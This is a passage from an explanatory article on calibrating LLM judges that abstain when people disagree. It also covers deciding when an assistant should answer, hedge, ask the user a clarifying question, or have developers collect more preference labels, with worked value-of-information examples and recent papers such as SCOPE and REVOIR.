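The system tended to abstain where people disagreed. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, an average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority when the system abstained, compared with 90.2% when it gave a verdict. The difference is statistically significant but moderate, so many of the abstentions must have another cause, such as the judge's lack of relevant information. The confidence score doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

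*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a different threshold. It shows the judge the answers in both orders, averages the two probabilities that the judge prefers A, and computes the entropy of the average. A preference that depends on the order therefore counts as uncertain. For example, if the judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, the average is 0.5 and the entropy is at its maximum.

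The threshold rule of Badshah and colleagues also allows more errors in the calibration data. With a target error rate of 10% and 100 accepted cases, it allows nine errors, compared with five under the rule of Jung and colleagues. The rules differ because they provide different guarantees. Badshah and colleagues limit the average error rate over possible calibration sets, so the error rate at a particular threshold can exceed the target. Jung and colleagues require at least 90% of calibration sets to produce a threshold that meets the target.

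With a target of 10%, the average error rates were between 9.7% and 9.9%. The share of pairs judged varied much more, from 25% for a small model on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, to 98% for a larger model on RewardBench. The experiments left out ties, so they excluded many pairs on which people have no clear preference. The guarantee requires future cases to resemble the calibration cases, so it can fail if a developer calibrates the judge on everyday questions and then uses it on political ones.

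### Labels describe the population, but the user can settle the case

Selecting cases by total uncertainty is a mistake when collecting expert labels, but it makes more sense when the system can ask the user. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, another thousand labels won't change that split, but one question can reveal which option this user prefers.

Suppose people value the answer they prefer at 1 and the other at 0. Without further information, choosing A has an expected value of 0.60. The table compares the gain from learning the population's exact vote share with the gain from asking the user.

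| Belief about the share preferring A | Gain from knowing the exact share | Gain from asking the user |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(3, 2) | 0.088 | 0.40 |
| Beta(60, 40) | 0.0007 | 0.40 |

Knowing the exact share helps only if most people turn out to prefer B, which is unlikely under the second belief. Asking the user is equally valuable under both beliefs, because each gives this user a 40% chance of preferring B. But the user's answer helps with one request, whereas labels improve the reply to every later user with a similar request. If a thousand such requests are expected, knowing the exact share is worth up to 88 under the first belief and 0.7 under the second.

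Even when predicted variance is high, not every question is worth asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The wood matters if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, but many users would accept any table. The paper defines the value of a question as the expected value of the best result after the answer, minus the expected value of the best result without it. This is the formula from the off-switch game, extended to many possible results.

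One paper trained an assistant on simulated users by hiding details of an image description and rewarding the assistant for recovering them. In a study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant produced images significantly closer to the ones people were trying to match, with fewer questions and in less time. Because participants had a target image, the study doesn't show how well the assistant would help users who are unsure what they want.

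### Answer, hedge, ask or seek labels

Whether to answer, hedge or ask depends on how people's preferences are split, how good the hedge is and how much value is lost by asking a question. Suppose again that people value their preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. A hedge that covers both readings is worth 0.80 to everyone, and asking a question first subtracts 0.15 from the value of the final answer.

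| Share who prefer A | Answer A | Hedge | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The system should answer directly for the 95-5 split and ask for the 60-40 split. If the penalty for asking were 0.30, asking would be worth only 0.70, and hedging would be best for the 60-40 split. Errors in the predicted variance can change these decisions. The variance of a single vote is 0.24 for a 60-40 split and about 0.05 for a 95-5 split. A model that predicts 0.05 when the correct value is 0.24 answers directly and scores 0.25 lower than if it had asked.

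Whether to collect labels is a separate decision that depends on how much evidence the model has about people's preferences and how often similar requests will come up. If good evidence shows that people are divided, the model should ask the user or hedge, and experts should spend their time on other cases. If there is little evidence and the topic is common, the developer should collect labels, and the system can ask the current user in the meantime. For a rare request, asking the user is usually enough.

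Sometimes there is no user to ask, for example when a preference model scores sampled answers during training. The developer then has to rely on labels and a cautious score. Training can still teach the chatbot to ask users later, as long as the reward doesn't penalize clarifying questions, as LLM judges tend to.

Acting first can also be better than asking if mistakes are easy to correct. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares the value of asking with the value of acting and then receiving a correction. Its system, REVOIR, lists possible intentions behind a request, simulates how the user would reply under each one, and asks only if the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks of asking. A question often saves nothing when the user can fix a wrong answer in one short message, but the system has to ask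 before taking an action that can't be undone.

On a set of household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked roughly one-fifth as many questions. It also beat a system that always asked by about 6 percentage points. A language model simulated the users in these tests. Real users may give vaguer answers or fail to notice a mistake, and either would change the trade-off between asking first and correcting later.
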